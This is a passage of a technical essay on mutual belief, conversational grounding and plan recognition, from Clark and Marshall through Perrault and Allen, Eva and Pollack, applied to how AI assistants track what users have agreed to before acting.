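Real users also break the axioms. They forget an address they typed ten minutes earlier and ask for it, or say they know how to restore a file and then enter a command that would overwrite it. The system can deal with this by recording what users think they know separately from what they have shown they know. The user's claim about restoring files is good evidence of their confidence, but the system should choose its explanation based on the command, which is better evidence of their skill.

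### Co-presence

When the system believes p and attributes p to the user, the two agree, but the belief isn't yet mutual. Clark and Marshall look for evidence of mutual belief in what they call triple co-presence, an event at which both people and the thing the belief is about are openly present together. If two people are looking at a candle on a table, for example, each assumes that the other is looking at the same time (simultaneity), is taking in what they see (attention) and would draw the same conclusions (rationality).

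Steel's five assumptions spell out this reasoning for one party. Clark and Marshall state it for both, in a form adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. Two people mutually know p if some state of affairs G meets three conditions:

1. Both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both that each has reason to believe that G holds.
3. G indicates to both that p.

Weak evidence for G can be enough if the assumptions are stronger. The table lists the main sources of such evidence and applies them to an assistant.

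| Source | Between two people | Between a user and an assistant | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a community | Two psychiatrists rely on Freud's theory | The user has said that they are an accountant, and the assistant has acknowledged it | Not every member knows the fact |
| Physical co-presence | Both look at the candle | Both have the same document open, and each can tell that the other has | One of them is looking elsewhere |
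| Linguistic co-presence | One mentions a film and then calls it "it" | The assistant has said that the shared copy is old | The listener didn't read, understand or remember it |

Shared membership in a community must also be mutually known. Clark and Marshall note that Ann may know that she and Bob both belong to Stanford University, but if Bob doesn't know that she does, he can misunderstand "the church" or "the library". Saying "Memorial Church" helps because he can tell from the name which community she has in mind.

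### Grounding and acceptance

Most of the relevant events in a conversation are remarks, and speakers need evidence that the listener has understood them. Grounding is the exchange of signals that provides this evidence. According to *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), people try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists acknowledgements, relevant next turns and continued attention as the usual positive signs of understanding.

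How much evidence a system needs before treating a belief as mutual depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan notes that a man who hates being stood up in public will want strong evidence that his friend has understood the arrangement. McEleney observes that when one person dictates a telephone number, the other can repeat it back. An assistant could likewise repeat back the recipient and date of a file before sending it.

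An assistant can also show how sure it is about which file the user means. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this depends on the AI expressing its uncertainty reliably and the person being able to interpret it.

Understanding a remark is different from accepting it. Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, built a program that treats these separately as it works out with a partner which object a description refers to. They tested it on a simplified version of a recorded conversation. Person A says, "See the weird creature." The program plays B, whose beliefs include two weird things, a plant in the corner and an aerial on the television, so it asks, "In the corner?" A answers, "No, on the television," and B says, "Okay."

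The program's rules treat these moves differently:

- If either person indicates that a description doesn't work, both adopt the belief that it has a fault. One objection is enough.
- If either then offers a new description and the other understands it, the new description becomes the one they are considering. Neither has yet agreed that it works.
- The belief that the description works becomes mutual only when one person accepts it and the other already believes that it works, normally because they proposed it.

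"In the corner?" became the description under discussion even though it referred to the wrong object. A system that recorded every proposal under discussion as settled would have chosen the plant.

Chu-Carroll and Carberry, in *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues*, apply the same distinction to plans. Their university adviser program stores the plan it shares with the student separately from proposed additions. An addition joins the shared plan only if the program and the student both believe it is appropriate. This rule also covers the program's own suggestions, so the program doesn't assume that a student who hasn't responded to a suggestion has agreed to it.

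### Unreliable messages

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved a limit on what such signals can achieve. If messages may fail to arrive, no exchange of messages can create common knowledge of something that wouldn't be common knowledge without them.

The standard illustration has two generals on separate hills. They will win only if they attack together, and they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without any communication. Suppose that some procedure did guarantee a joint attack, and take the case in which it succeeds with the fewest messages delivered:

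1. The general who sent the last of these messages can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way.
2. Because the procedure never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost.
3. The attack therefore succeeds with one message fewer, which contradicts the choice of the smallest case.

In principle, an assistant and its user can't become certain that a belief is mutual by exchanging messages that might not arrive. Suppose the assistant writes that the shared copy is old and the user answers "OK". The user can't be certain that the "OK" arrived. If the assistant acknowledges it, the assistant can't be certain that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

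Conversation still succeeds because people settle for belief, whereas the theorem is about knowledge, which can't be wrong. If both parties take it for granted that messages on the screen get through, a single message can serve as Clark and Marshall's G and produce mutual belief immediately. This belief will be false on the rare occasion when a message is lost, but that usually does little harm because, unlike the generals, the two parties don't have to act at the same instant and can repair a misunderstanding when they notice it.

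Such repairs are a small part of ordinary talk. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Matthew Purver found that about 3.5% of turns in a sample of British conversation, 418 of 11,800, involved a breakdown that led to a request for clarification. The count leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed. Sending an email or deleting a folder is closer to the generals' attack, because a later repair may come too late. An explicit confirmation is worth the extra turn before such actions.

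### Do people keep track of what is shared?

These accounts suggest that people consult what they share with a partner whenever they speak or listen. Boaz Keysar and colleagues challenged this in an experiment published in 2000. A listener and a speaker sat on opposite sides of a set of shelves. The listener could see every object, but panels hid some of them from the speaker, and the listener knew which. The speaker asked for "the small candle" when the smallest candle was hidden from the speaker. Listeners often looked at the hidden candle first and sometimes reached for it before choosing the right one. In a 2003 study, Keysar, Lin and Barr had listeners hide a roll of tape in a bag themselves. When the speaker then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view, many listeners tried to move the bag.

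Keysar infers that listeners start from their own perspective and use what they know about the speaker to correct mistakes. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell replied in 2003 that the hidden candle fitted the words "small candle" better than the visible one did, which gave it an unfair advantage. When they used a hidden object and a visible object that fitted equally well, listeners favoured the visible one from the start, although the hidden one still distracted them. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) found that listeners could use the speaker's view to predict which object a half-finished description would pick out. Shared knowledge therefore seems to influence listeners early, but what only they can see still affects them.

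More recent work suggests that people save effort where they can. In *Belief Neglect*, participants ignored another person's beliefs when they could predict that person's behaviour without considering them. They appeared to do this by default, and they became sensitive to beliefs only with training.

A user who writes "the budget" may mean the copy on their own laptop without having considered which copies the assistant can see. So the short wording is weak evidence that the user thinks the choice of file is mutual.

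Keysar also proposed a standard for such experiments in *Unconfounding Common Ground*. To show that common ground has an effect, an experimenter must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is shared. Otherwise, the information itself may have caused the result.

### What language models treat as agreed

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model assistants distinguish a proposal the user accepted from one the user never answered. It uses pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant makes the same proposal, such as declining future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one history and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. A pair counts as correct only if the assistant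 does both, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero.

The benchmark has 160 scenarios, with histories of 18 sessions over several months. The team tested four models with four memory systems, which are programs that store and retrieve notes from earlier conversations. The best combinations got only 23% of the pairs right. When given the full history instead, the models got between 3% and 14% right, so information lost by the memory systems can't be the whole problem. All four models were small or fast ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini, and the strongest current models might do better.

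A low score can mean that an assistant acted on proposals the user ignored or failed to act on ones the user accepted, so Chen and colleagues also counted how often it carried out an ignored proposal. For the Qwen model with a memory system called Mem0, the rate was 26%. It rose to 53% when the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals but nothing about the user's response. This resembles the fault in Wilks and Bien's shortcut, since a proposal without its source can look like an instruction.

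Adding a note of whether the user had accepted a proposal raised Qwen's score on the pairs from 9% to 34% and DeepSeek's from 7% to 41%, while Gemini's stayed near zero. Further instructions on how to use the note had mixed effects. When a user accepted a proposal only for certain situations, even the best set-up handled only 43% of pairs correctly, acting within those limits and asking outside them. The team's remedy, which records the status of each proposal and checks it before any consequential action, improved results in every configuration tested, without retraining the models.

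Language models have behaved similarly within a single conversation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which models made fewer grounding moves than people did and tended to presume common ground instead of establishing it.

An older experiment tried to correct this by making the model write down both sides' beliefs. In *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave two agents separate lists of friends and asked them to find the one friend on both lists. Before each turn, the model wrote down its own best guess and the guess it attributed to its partner. It then wrote a message to resolve the difference. The success rate rose from 10.67% to 24.33% with GPT-3.5, but only from 75% to 76% with GPT-4, which had much less room to improve.

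### Unread replies and lost context

Language-model assistants often write long replies, and a user may read only the beginning, so Clark and Marshall's attention assumption is doubtful for the rest. If a warning about the file's date is in the ninth paragraph and the user answers "Thanks", the assistant has evidence that the user received the reply but almost none that they noticed the warning.

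In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss errors in replies. In a pilot, 21 people each judged three prepared replies about everyday decisions. One reply was correct, one broke a requirement that the person had in front of them, and one made a factual error that contradicted its own sources. Six people noticed the broken requirement, and one noticed the factual error.

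The main experiment had 180 participants, and for half of them the assistant asked two questions before it answered. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. The questions and the tailored answers came together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two made people less careful. But it does show that a successful exchange of questions and answers isn't evidence that the user has examined the reply that follows. Users' descriptions of their own habits aren't evidence of this either, since 143 of the 180 said that they always or often compared options and checked details when they worked with AI.

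A better sign is that the user responds to the particular point, for example by answering a question about it or changing the request. The system can make this more likely by putting the warning first and asking about it directly. Until the user responds to the warning, the system should record that it has displayed it and leave the belief unmarked.

The opposite problem arises when the assistant loses part of the conversation. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so many assistants replace older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out this morning's correction, the user still has good reason to consider it mutual, but the system no longer has an entry for it. Storing more doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues found that information about acceptance could be lost when the system wrote its notes or searched them, and that models sometimes failed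 to use it even when their input included it.

The system should keep a separate record of agreed points, with the source, date and status of each, so that they would not be lost when the conversation is summarized. If the user mentions "the version we agreed on" and the record contains no such version, the system should say so and ask which version the user means. If it guessed from its own beliefs instead, the user might not realize that the agreed version had been lost.

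### The budget request over six turns

The budget example shows how these rules work together. The conversation goes as follows:

1. The user mentions having corrected the budget totals this morning.
2. The system replies that it understands the totals are new as of this morning.
3. The user asks it to send the budget to Dana.
4. The system says that the shared copy dates from yesterday and asks where the corrected one is.
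5. The user answers that it was still on their laptop and that they have now uploaded it.
6. The system says that the shared copy now has the new totals and that it has sent the file to Dana.

The table gives the status of three beliefs after each turn. "Provisional" means one party has stated the belief and the other has confirmed it, but the first hasn't yet reacted to the confirmation.

| After turn | The user corrected the totals this morning | The shared copy has the corrected totals | The corrected file has gone to Dana |
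|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user believes it, and the system accepts it | No entry | No entry |
| 2 | Provisional | No entry | No entry |
| 3 | Mutual, because the user carried on without objecting | The system believes it doesn't. The user probably believes it does | Both believe that it hasn't |
| 4 | Mutual | The system has said that it doesn't, and the user hasn't responded | Both believe that it hasn't |
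| 5 | Mutual | It is mutual that it didn't at turn 3. The user believes it does now, and the system hasn't checked | Both believe that it hasn't |
| 6 | Mutual | Provisional | The system believes it and has said so. The user hasn't responded |

At turn 3, the system has to block the default rule, because it learned the file's date by opening the file and the user may not have looked. It instead attributes the opposite belief to the user, based on turn 1 and the request. Because that attribution is tentative, the system asks at turn 4. The user's answer confirms that they held the belief but no longer do, so the system closes the old entry and opens a new one dated turn 5.

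If a summary had removed turns 1 and 2, the system would have had only a request for a budget and a file dated yesterday. With no evidence of a mismatch, it would have given Dana the old totals.

After turn 6, the system still can't mark the last belief as mutual, because the user may have closed the window. If the user next asks, "Has Dana replied to the email?", they are assuming the email was sent, so the system can then mark the belief that it was sent as mutual. It is less certain that the user noticed which version was sent, since they could ask the same question either way.

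## Working back from an utterance to the goal behind it

Once a system has a record of what the user believes, it can start to work out why the user said something. Plan recognition means inferring the goal and the intended steps behind an action or utterance. James Allen, Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault developed the classic version at the University of Toronto in the late 1970s. They treated speaking as an action that people plan like any other. A speaker reasons from a goal to an utterance, and a listener who knows how speakers plan can follow the same steps backwards.

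### Speech acts as operators

A planning program represents each kind of action as an operator, which lists the action's preconditions and effects. In Cohen and Perrault's operator for moving, the precondition is that the agent is at the starting point, and the effect is that the agent is at the destination. The program treats everything not listed as an effect as unchanged. To make a plan, it starts from the goal, finds an operator whose effect achieves it, and adds any precondition that doesn't yet hold as a new goal.

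Every operator also has the precondition that whoever performs the action wants to do it. If a plan requires someone else to act and that person doesn't yet want to, the program has to change what they want, which it can do by adding a request to the plan.

Perrault and Allen define informing and requesting as operators. Each operator has preconditions, effects, and a body, which is the state the speaker must bring about to perform the act. In the table, the user U is speaking to the system S.

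| Operator | Precondition | Body | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFORM: U tells S that p | U knows that p and wants to tell S | S believes that U wants S to know that p | S knows that p |
| REQUEST: U asks S to do something | U wants S to do it | S believes that U wants S to do it | S wants to do it |

S's decision to believe the statement or grant the request comes between the body and the effect. Perrault and Allen admit that their version of this decision is simplistic, since S decides to believe p merely because U wants S to know it.

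Questions are requests for information, but a traveller who doesn't know the departure time can't plan for the clerk to say "3:15". Perrault and Allen therefore add INFORMREF, a variant of INFORM that means telling someone what fits a description. "When does the train leave?" is a REQUEST that the clerk perform an INFORMREF of the departure time. INFORMIF is the equivalent act for yes-or-no questions.

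An example from Perrault and colleagues shows how the operators combine. OSCAR, the early program that planned its own requests and statements, is outside a closed room. Its goal is to get in, and it believes that the user is inside, so it can plan to ask the user to open the door. If opening the door requires a key and OSCAR believes that the user doesn't know where the key is, it also tells the user where to find it: "Please open the door. The key is in the closet."

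### Simple inference rules

To recognise a plan, the system follows these links in reverse. Write W_U(p) for "U wants p", where p can be a state of affairs or an action. The main rules are:

- **From action to effect.** If S believes that U wants an action to happen, U plausibly wants its effect. Someone who wants to board the Montreal train plausibly wants to be on it.
- **From precondition to action.** If S believes that U wants p, and p is a precondition of some action, U plausibly wants that action to happen. Someone who wants to be at the gate when the train leaves plausibly wants to board it.
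- **From body to action.** If S believes that U wants the state described in an action's body, U is plausibly performing that action. Someone who wants S to believe that they want the door open is plausibly making a request.
- **From wanting to know whether p to wanting p.** Someone who asks whether the train is on time plausibly wants it to be. A twin rule infers that they want ¬p, because a passenger who is running late may be hoping for a delay.

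In symbols, the first rule is

B_S(W_U(action)) ⇒ B_S(W_U(effect))

where the arrow means "makes it plausible that". None of the rules guarantees a true conclusion.

### How a complex rule brings in nested belief

The simple rules suit an observer who watches someone and guesses what they are after. In conversation, however, the speaker often relies on the listener to make the inference. Perrault and Allen cover this case by putting "S believes that U wants" in front of both halves of a simple rule:

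B_S(W_U(B_S(W_U(action)))) ⇒ B_S(W_U(B_S(W_U(effect))))

Suppose S believes that U wants S to recognise that U wants the action. By this rule, U plausibly also wants S to recognise that U wants the effect. Each side of the rule has the form of a level 3 belief, with "wants" in place of each of the user's beliefs.

The complex rule works only if U expects S to know the simple one. Cohen and Perrault make this expectation one of their principles of planning: everyone expects everyone else to plan in the same way. S also needs nested beliefs to judge the result. When S considers whether U could be requesting an action, it checks the action's preconditions against what S believes U believes S believes, which is level 2.

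### Two routes from "Can you tell me the secret?"

Perrault and Allen use the question "Can you tell me the secret?" to introduce the difference between guessing a goal and recognising an intended one. Telling a secret requires knowing it, so the steps are those of their full derivation for "Do you know the secret?" A listener who uses only the simple rules reasons as follows:

1. U wants S to say whether S knows the secret.
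2. The answer would let U know whether S knows it, so U wants to know this.
3. U plausibly wants S to know the secret.
4. Knowing the secret is a precondition of telling it, so U plausibly wants S to tell it.
5. Telling the secret would let U know it, so U plausibly wants to know the secret.

On this route, S has no evidence that U meant S to get past the first two steps. U may have wanted only a yes or no. If S tells the secret, it does so to be helpful.

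On the other route, S uses complex rules, so each of the first four conclusions begins "U wants S to recognise that". The fourth becomes "U wants S to recognise that U wants S to tell the secret". This is the body of a REQUEST, so S concludes that U has asked for the secret, although U's literal question was only about S's ability.

The program can't handle a third reading. If both parties know that U already knows the secret, the question may be an offer to tell it to S.

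The first two routes can both end with S telling the secret, but they differ when S can't or won't tell it. Allen and Perrault illustrate this in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* with the question "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" If the question is literal, a clerk who can't give the departure time can just answer yes or no. If it is a request for the time, the clerk should also explain why they can't give it.

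If an assistant can act, whether the user intended it to infer a goal also affects what it has permission to do. Suppose a user asks, "Can you see the corrected budget on the shared drive?" The assistant might guess that the user wants Dana to have it. If the user didn't intend that inference, the assistant should offer to send the file rather than send it, because sending it would be the assistant's own idea. The user is more likely to have intended the inference if they have just said that Dana is waiting for the budget and they know that the assistant can send email. A user who thinks the assistant can only read files can't be expecting it to treat the question as a request to send one.

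### Ranking the competing inferences

Several rules usually apply at each step, so the system has to choose among them. Perrault and Allen's program reasons forwards from the utterance and backwards from goals it expects the speaker to have, and tries to join the two lines of reasoning. It rates each partial plan and works on the most promising first. When incompatible inferences branch from the same partial plan, the program divides that plan's rating among them.

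A plan scores lower if it includes an action whose effects already hold. For example, if a speaker asks "Do you have the salt?" of someone who is plainly holding it, the speaker would learn nothing new from a literal answer, so the hearer looks for a further purpose and finds a request to pass the salt. A plan also scores lower if the person meant to carry out an action can't do it.

The program ranks intended inferences above unintended ones, on the assumption that speakers usually intend listeners to recognise their goals. It drops this ranking if the complex rules lead to several mutually exclusive conclusions, because the speaker couldn't then count on the listener to pick the right one.

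Perrault and Allen's definition of knowing explains why two similar questions about a train called the RAPIDO work differently. Someone who asks "Do you know that the RAPIDO is late?" might want the hearer to know this or not to know it. Under the definition, not knowing that the train is late implies that it is late and that the hearer doesn't believe so. Nobody could sensibly try to bring that about by revealing it to the hearer. The hearer therefore concludes that the speaker wants them to know, and takes the question as a way of saying that the train is late. "Do you believe that the RAPIDO is late?" leaves both possibilities open, and the hearer treats it as an ordinary question.

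Expectations can override the usual reading of an utterance. "Can you write a sort/merge?" is often a request for a program that sorts and merges data, but an employer who says it to each job candidate in a room is asking about their skills.

The heuristics don't handle every case. "Can you reach the salt?" and "Are you able to reach the salt?" have the same literal meaning, but normally only the first is a request. Perrault and Allen saw no obvious way to separate them without making the ratings depend on the wording, which their theory was meant to ignore once the system had worked out the literal meaning.

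### Why the railway clerk volunteers the gate

After inferring a plan, the system looks for obstacles, which are goals that the speaker can't easily achieve without help. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The passenger didn't ask for the gate. Plan recognition explains the answer like this:

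1. The passenger wants to know the departure time.
2. The clerk expects people at the desk to want either to board a train or to meet one. This question fits boarding the train to Montreal.
3. To board, the passenger has to be at the right gate at the right time, and so needs to know both.
4. The clerk believes that the passenger knows neither, and supplies both.

The same reasoning lets the clerk answer an incomplete question such as "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The station is in Toronto, so a train to Windsor is a departing one and the passenger probably wants to board it. The passenger already knows the time but probably not the gate, so the clerk replies, "Gate 8."

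Both answers depend on level 1, because the clerk has to consider what the passenger knows. A clerk who used default attribution would assume that passengers know the gates too, find no obstacle, and give the first passenger only the time.

Sometimes the clerk can't tell which plan the passenger has. "When is the Windsor train?" could come from someone travelling to Windsor or from someone meeting a train from there. The clerk suspends its inference and adopts a new goal of finding out which. It plans a question in the usual way and asks, "The train to Windsor?" When the passenger says yes, the clerk resumes its inference and answers, "3:15."

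### Eva

*Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a much larger program built on the same ideas, which holds spoken conversations through an animated character. Eva infers the user's plan, checks it for obstacles, and plans its own questions, statements and actions to overcome them.

It represents beliefs with an operator like B, and goals with an operator for persistent goals. X has a persistent goal to bring about P, for a reason Q, if three conditions hold:

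- X doesn't yet believe that P is true.
- X has chosen that P should eventually be true.
- X will keep this goal at least until X believes that P is true, believes that P is impossible, or no longer believes Q.

An intention is a persistent goal to have done a particular action. Eva stores each goal with the reason for it, which is often another goal, so its goals form chains. If the user no longer wants an appointment, Eva can drop the intention to book one and any questions that served only that purpose.

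Eva also separates preconditions, which it can try to bring about, from applicability conditions, which it can't. Having an appointment is a precondition of a vaccination, and Eva can arrange the appointment. Vaccine being in stock at the pharmacy is an applicability condition, so if the pharmacy has none, Eva has to abandon that plan and look for another.

Cohen and Galescu trace a conversation that starts when the user asks whether there are any Covid vaccination centres nearby:

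1. **Inferring the plan.** Eva infers that the user wants to know which centres are nearby, and so may want to go to one. It then infers that the user wants to do what people normally do there, which is to have a vaccination.
2. **Helping and checking.** Eva names a pharmacy and gives the route, because the user would need it. If Eva puts the probability of an inferred intention below 0.6, it checks with the user. Here it asks whether the user would like a vaccination, and the user says yes.
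3. **Looking for obstacles.** Eva doesn't know whether the pharmacy has any vaccine. It believes that the pharmacy knows, so it puts the question to the pharmacy instead of the user. It then asks the user's age, because it has to establish whether the user is eligible.
4. **Explaining a question.** The user asks why Eva wants to know. Eva says that it needs to determine whether the user is eligible, and then asks again. The user is a 45-year-old teacher, and Eva's rules make essential workers of that age eligible.
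5. **Making the appointment.** Eva offers to book an appointment and asks for a date. The user replies, "Monday the earliest time available." Eva finds that this is 9 am, checks that the user wants it, and makes the booking.

To explain its question about age, Eva follows the chain of goals upwards from the question. The nearest goal is to know the user's age, but the user can already tell that Eva wants this. The highest goal is the user's own wish for a vaccination, which doesn't explain why age matters. Eva therefore gives the lowest goal in the chain that it thinks the user doesn't already know. A good explanation depends on what Eva believes the user believes about Eva's goals.

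### Eva and learned systems

Cohen (2018), in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research*, argues that systems trained on recorded conversations imitate dialogue without taking part in it, because they don't try to achieve anything by speaking or try another way when they fail. He gives the example of someone who asks where the film *Dunkirk* is playing. A helpful reply would name the cinema, add that the showing has sold out, and offer tickets for another showing. To produce this reply, a system has to infer that the person wants to see the film, recognize that their plan to do so will fail, and find another plan that achieves the same goal.

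Cohen and Galescu claim three further advantages for Eva. It can explain each of its utterances, because it has a plan behind every one. It doesn't have to relearn how to hold a conversation for each new subject. It can also reason about an answer such as "not before 11am", which many booking systems can't accept because they require a single time.

Cohen and Galescu's evidence about language models is thin. They informally questioned an early version of ChatGPT, which wrongly described plan-based systems as following a predetermined script. When they corrected it, it agreed and then repeated the mistake in its next paragraph. Current assistants have long surpassed that model. They also pursue goals over many steps and try again when something fails, so Cohen's 2018 criticism no longer fits them well. Cohen and Galescu consider a competitive evaluation of Eva premature, so they have no measurements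 showing that it serves users better than a learned system.

The claim that Eva can explain its questions is stronger, because Eva takes its answer to "Why do you ask?" from the plan that produced the question. A language model can answer too, but it composes its answer afterwards, and nothing guarantees that the answer matches what led to the question. Eva's explanation can still rest on a false belief about the user, but a developer can find that belief in the plan and correct it.

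Eva uses XLM-RoBERTa, which the team trained further on pairs of sentences and logical formulas, to translate the user's words into a formula. The planner decides what to say, and a language model can then rephrase the result in more natural English. Cohen and Galescu don't let the language model choose the content, because it isn't sensitive to what the system is trying to convey. In his earlier paper, Cohen suggested using a planner to help generate training data for a learned system. The planner would play both sides of many conversations, and people would put its formulas into ordinary words.

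### Objections and replies

One objection is that somebody has to write the operators by hand. The railway program can manage with two expected goals, but an office assistant would need operators for thousands of actions. If an operator is missing a precondition, the system can overlook an obstacle. For example, if nobody has recorded that boarding requires knowing the gate, the clerk will never mention the gate.

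Cohen and Galescu reply that the rules of conversation stay the same from one subject to the next, so developers need to add only the new actions and facts. Cohen expects much of this knowledge to come from existing software interfaces and databases, and some from crowd workers and written texts. But Cohen and Galescu list a tool for supplying it as the most important thing Eva lacks. A language model could plausibly draft operators from a product's documentation, though someone would have to check the drafts for missing preconditions.

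Search is also difficult because the number of possible plans multiplies with each step, and the complex rules add more by allowing the same inference at more than one depth. Perrault and Allen answer that they are explaining what makes an interpretation correct, and that a practical program would use short cuts for most of the chains. They doubt that short cuts could replace all searching for less standard requests such as "John asked me to ask you to leave."

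Eva reduces the problem by planning mainly its next action instead of the whole conversation. It also lowers the probability of an inferred goal as the chain of rules grows longer or splits into alternatives, and asks the user when the probability is too low. Cohen and Galescu present Eva as a counterexample to the view that this kind of reasoning is too slow for live conversation. Eva shows that the method can keep up in the subjects they have tried, but an assistant with access to all of someone's files and accounts would have far more actions to consider.

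A deeper objection is that successful conversation may not depend on recognising plans reliably at all. *Plans and Situated Actions* describes a view in which people respond to one another as circumstances arise and understand each other by detecting and repairing differences. The plan-based programs do make some repairs, as when the clerk asks "The train to Windsor?" or Eva checks whether the user wants a vaccination. But they ask only when they detect uncertainty about the user's plan. If a program rates the wrong plan highly, it acts on that plan, and the user has to make any repair.

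The method also assumes that everyone shares one set of operators. Under Perrault and Allen's axioms, every agent believes that each action has the preconditions and effects on the program's list. This lets a listener retrace a speaker's reasoning, but the method can't represent a speaker who is mistaken about what an action does. Cohen and Galescu note that a system could store different operators for different people. For a patient, the supply of vaccine is an applicability condition, but a vaccination centre can order more and so could treat it as an ordinary precondition. Both are right about what they can do. When the user's operators are wrong, the system has to infer the goal from a plan that it knows won't work.

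## Finding the goal when user and system disagree about the facts

People often ask for help with plans that won't work. To infer the goal of such a request, a system has to reason from what the user thinks the action will do, even if the system believes otherwise. It then has to consider whether the mistake is its own and, if not, explain where the plan fails.

### Pollack's objection to a single set of beliefs

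Martha Pollack's 1986 paper *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* begins with a gap in James Allen's rule for inferring an action from one of its preconditions. The rule doesn't specify who believes that the action has that precondition. If only the system believes it, the user may have no such plan. If the user believes it, the system needs a way to find that out. The question didn't arise in Allen's program because it used the same list of actions for the user and the system.

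Pollack treats a plan as a state of mind. She imagines planning to find out how her friend Kathy feels by phoning the hospital and asking for Kathy's room. If the hospital has already discharged Kathy, the call won't achieve the goal, but Pollack still has the plan. On her definition, a user has a plan to do something by means of a set of acts if the user:

1. believes that they can do each act;
2. believes that doing the acts will achieve the goal;
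3. believes that each act plays a role in the plan;
4. intends to do each act;
5. intends to do the acts as a way of achieving the goal;
6. intends each act to play its role.

The plan is invalid if one of the beliefs is false and the user therefore can't carry out one of the intentions. The system can judge this only by comparing the user's beliefs with its own.

An act can contribute to a plan by generating or enabling another act. It *generates* another act if doing the first is a way of doing the second. For example, typing a delete command in a mail program generates deleting the current message. It *enables* another act if it creates the circumstances that act needs. For example, the user might first select message 15 so that the delete command removes that message. Pollack's model covers only plans in which each act generates the next, so it leaves out plans that need preparatory steps.

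### Tom and the mail file

In Pollack's main example, a user wants to prevent Tom from reading their mail file and asks how to set its permissions to "faculty-read only". The request and the goal are both explicit. The system attributes three beliefs to the user, and may disagree with any of them:

- The user can set this permission.
- Setting it would keep Tom out.
- The user can keep Tom out.

Pollack calls an act unexecutable if the user can't do it, and a plan ill-formed if its acts wouldn't achieve what the user expects. The table gives the system's own view of the three questions and a fitting reply. Pollack supplies the replies in the first five rows, and the next two follow the same pattern.

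| Can the user set the permission? | Would it keep Tom out? | Can the user keep Tom out at all? | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Give the command |
| No | Yes | Yes | Say that the user can't set it, and suggest moving the file into a password-protected subdirectory |
| No | Yes | No | Say that the user can neither set it nor keep Tom out |
| Yes | No | Yes | Give the command, but warn that file permissions don't apply to Tom, who manages the system |
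| No | No | Yes | Say that the user can't set it and that it wouldn't stop Tom anyway |
| Yes | No | No | Give the command, but warn that neither it nor anything else will stop Tom |
| No | No | No | Say that the user can't set it, that it wouldn't work, and that nothing else will |
| Yes | Yes | No | None, because this combination is contradictory |

The last row is impossible because of how the three questions are related. If the user can do an act, and the act generates the goal, then the user can achieve the goal:

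can(act) ∧ generates(act, goal) → can(goal)

Nothing rules out the other seven. A permission might be one that would stop Tom but that this computer doesn't offer, for instance.

The second row shows why the goal matters. A system that considered only the request could just say that the setting was unavailable, but one that has also inferred what the setting was for can suggest the subdirectory. Pollack adds that the errors in a plan don't completely determine the reply, since the system also has to judge what is relevant. In the fourth row, for example, the system might leave out the command.

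### Ill-formed plans and incoherent questions

Sometimes a listener can't see any plan behind a question. Pollack compares two speakers who both want to talk to Kathy. One asks for the hospital's phone number, although Kathy has gone home. This speaker's plan is ill-formed, and a helpful listener would explain that Kathy has left. The other asks how to stand on their head. That question is incoherent, and a reasonable reply is "Huh?"

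Pollack's six conditions don't distinguish the two cases, because both speakers believe that their act will lead to talking to Kathy, and both intend it to. But the listener can explain only the first speaker's belief, so Pollack also requires the listener to find an explanation for each link in the plan. Each explanation combines a general rule, that one kind of act generates another when a condition C holds, with the speaker's belief that C holds. In the hospital case, the rule is that phoning a place lets you talk to someone who is there, and the speaker believes that Kathy is there. The listener can then see that the rule is right and the condition is false. In the headstand case, the listener knows no rule that connects headstands with phone calls.

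The same words can be coherent or incoherent, depending on what the listener believes about the speaker. If the user and the system mutually believe that Tom is a member of the faculty, the system can't explain why the user expects a faculty-only permission to keep Tom out.

To find explanations, the system starts from its own beliefs and varies them. Suppose it believes that restricting a file to a group keeps a person out if two conditions hold: the person isn't in the group, and the person isn't the system manager. Tom is the system manager. The system can explain the user's mistake in two ways:

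- **The user knows the rule but has a fact wrong.** They know that the system manager can read everything, but don't know that Tom has that job. The system should tell them that he does.
- **The user's rule lacks a condition.** They think that being outside the group is enough to keep someone out. The system should tell them that file permissions don't apply to the system manager.

The goal is the same either way, but the correction the user needs depends on which explanation is right. If the user and the system both already know Tom's job, only the second explanation is possible. If the system can't tell which explanation is right, it can mention both facts, as one of Pollack's sample replies does.

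Pollack implemented the model in SPIRIT, a demonstration program that answers questions about computer mail. It handles only a few key examples, and because it can't judge relevance, it always gives the fullest answer. Its developer also has to anticipate the kinds of mistake users make, because SPIRIT would treat a sensible question as incoherent if none of its rules covered the user's mistake. A language model could suggest many more possible mistakes, but the system would still need to check each one against what the user had said and done.

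### Who is mistaken

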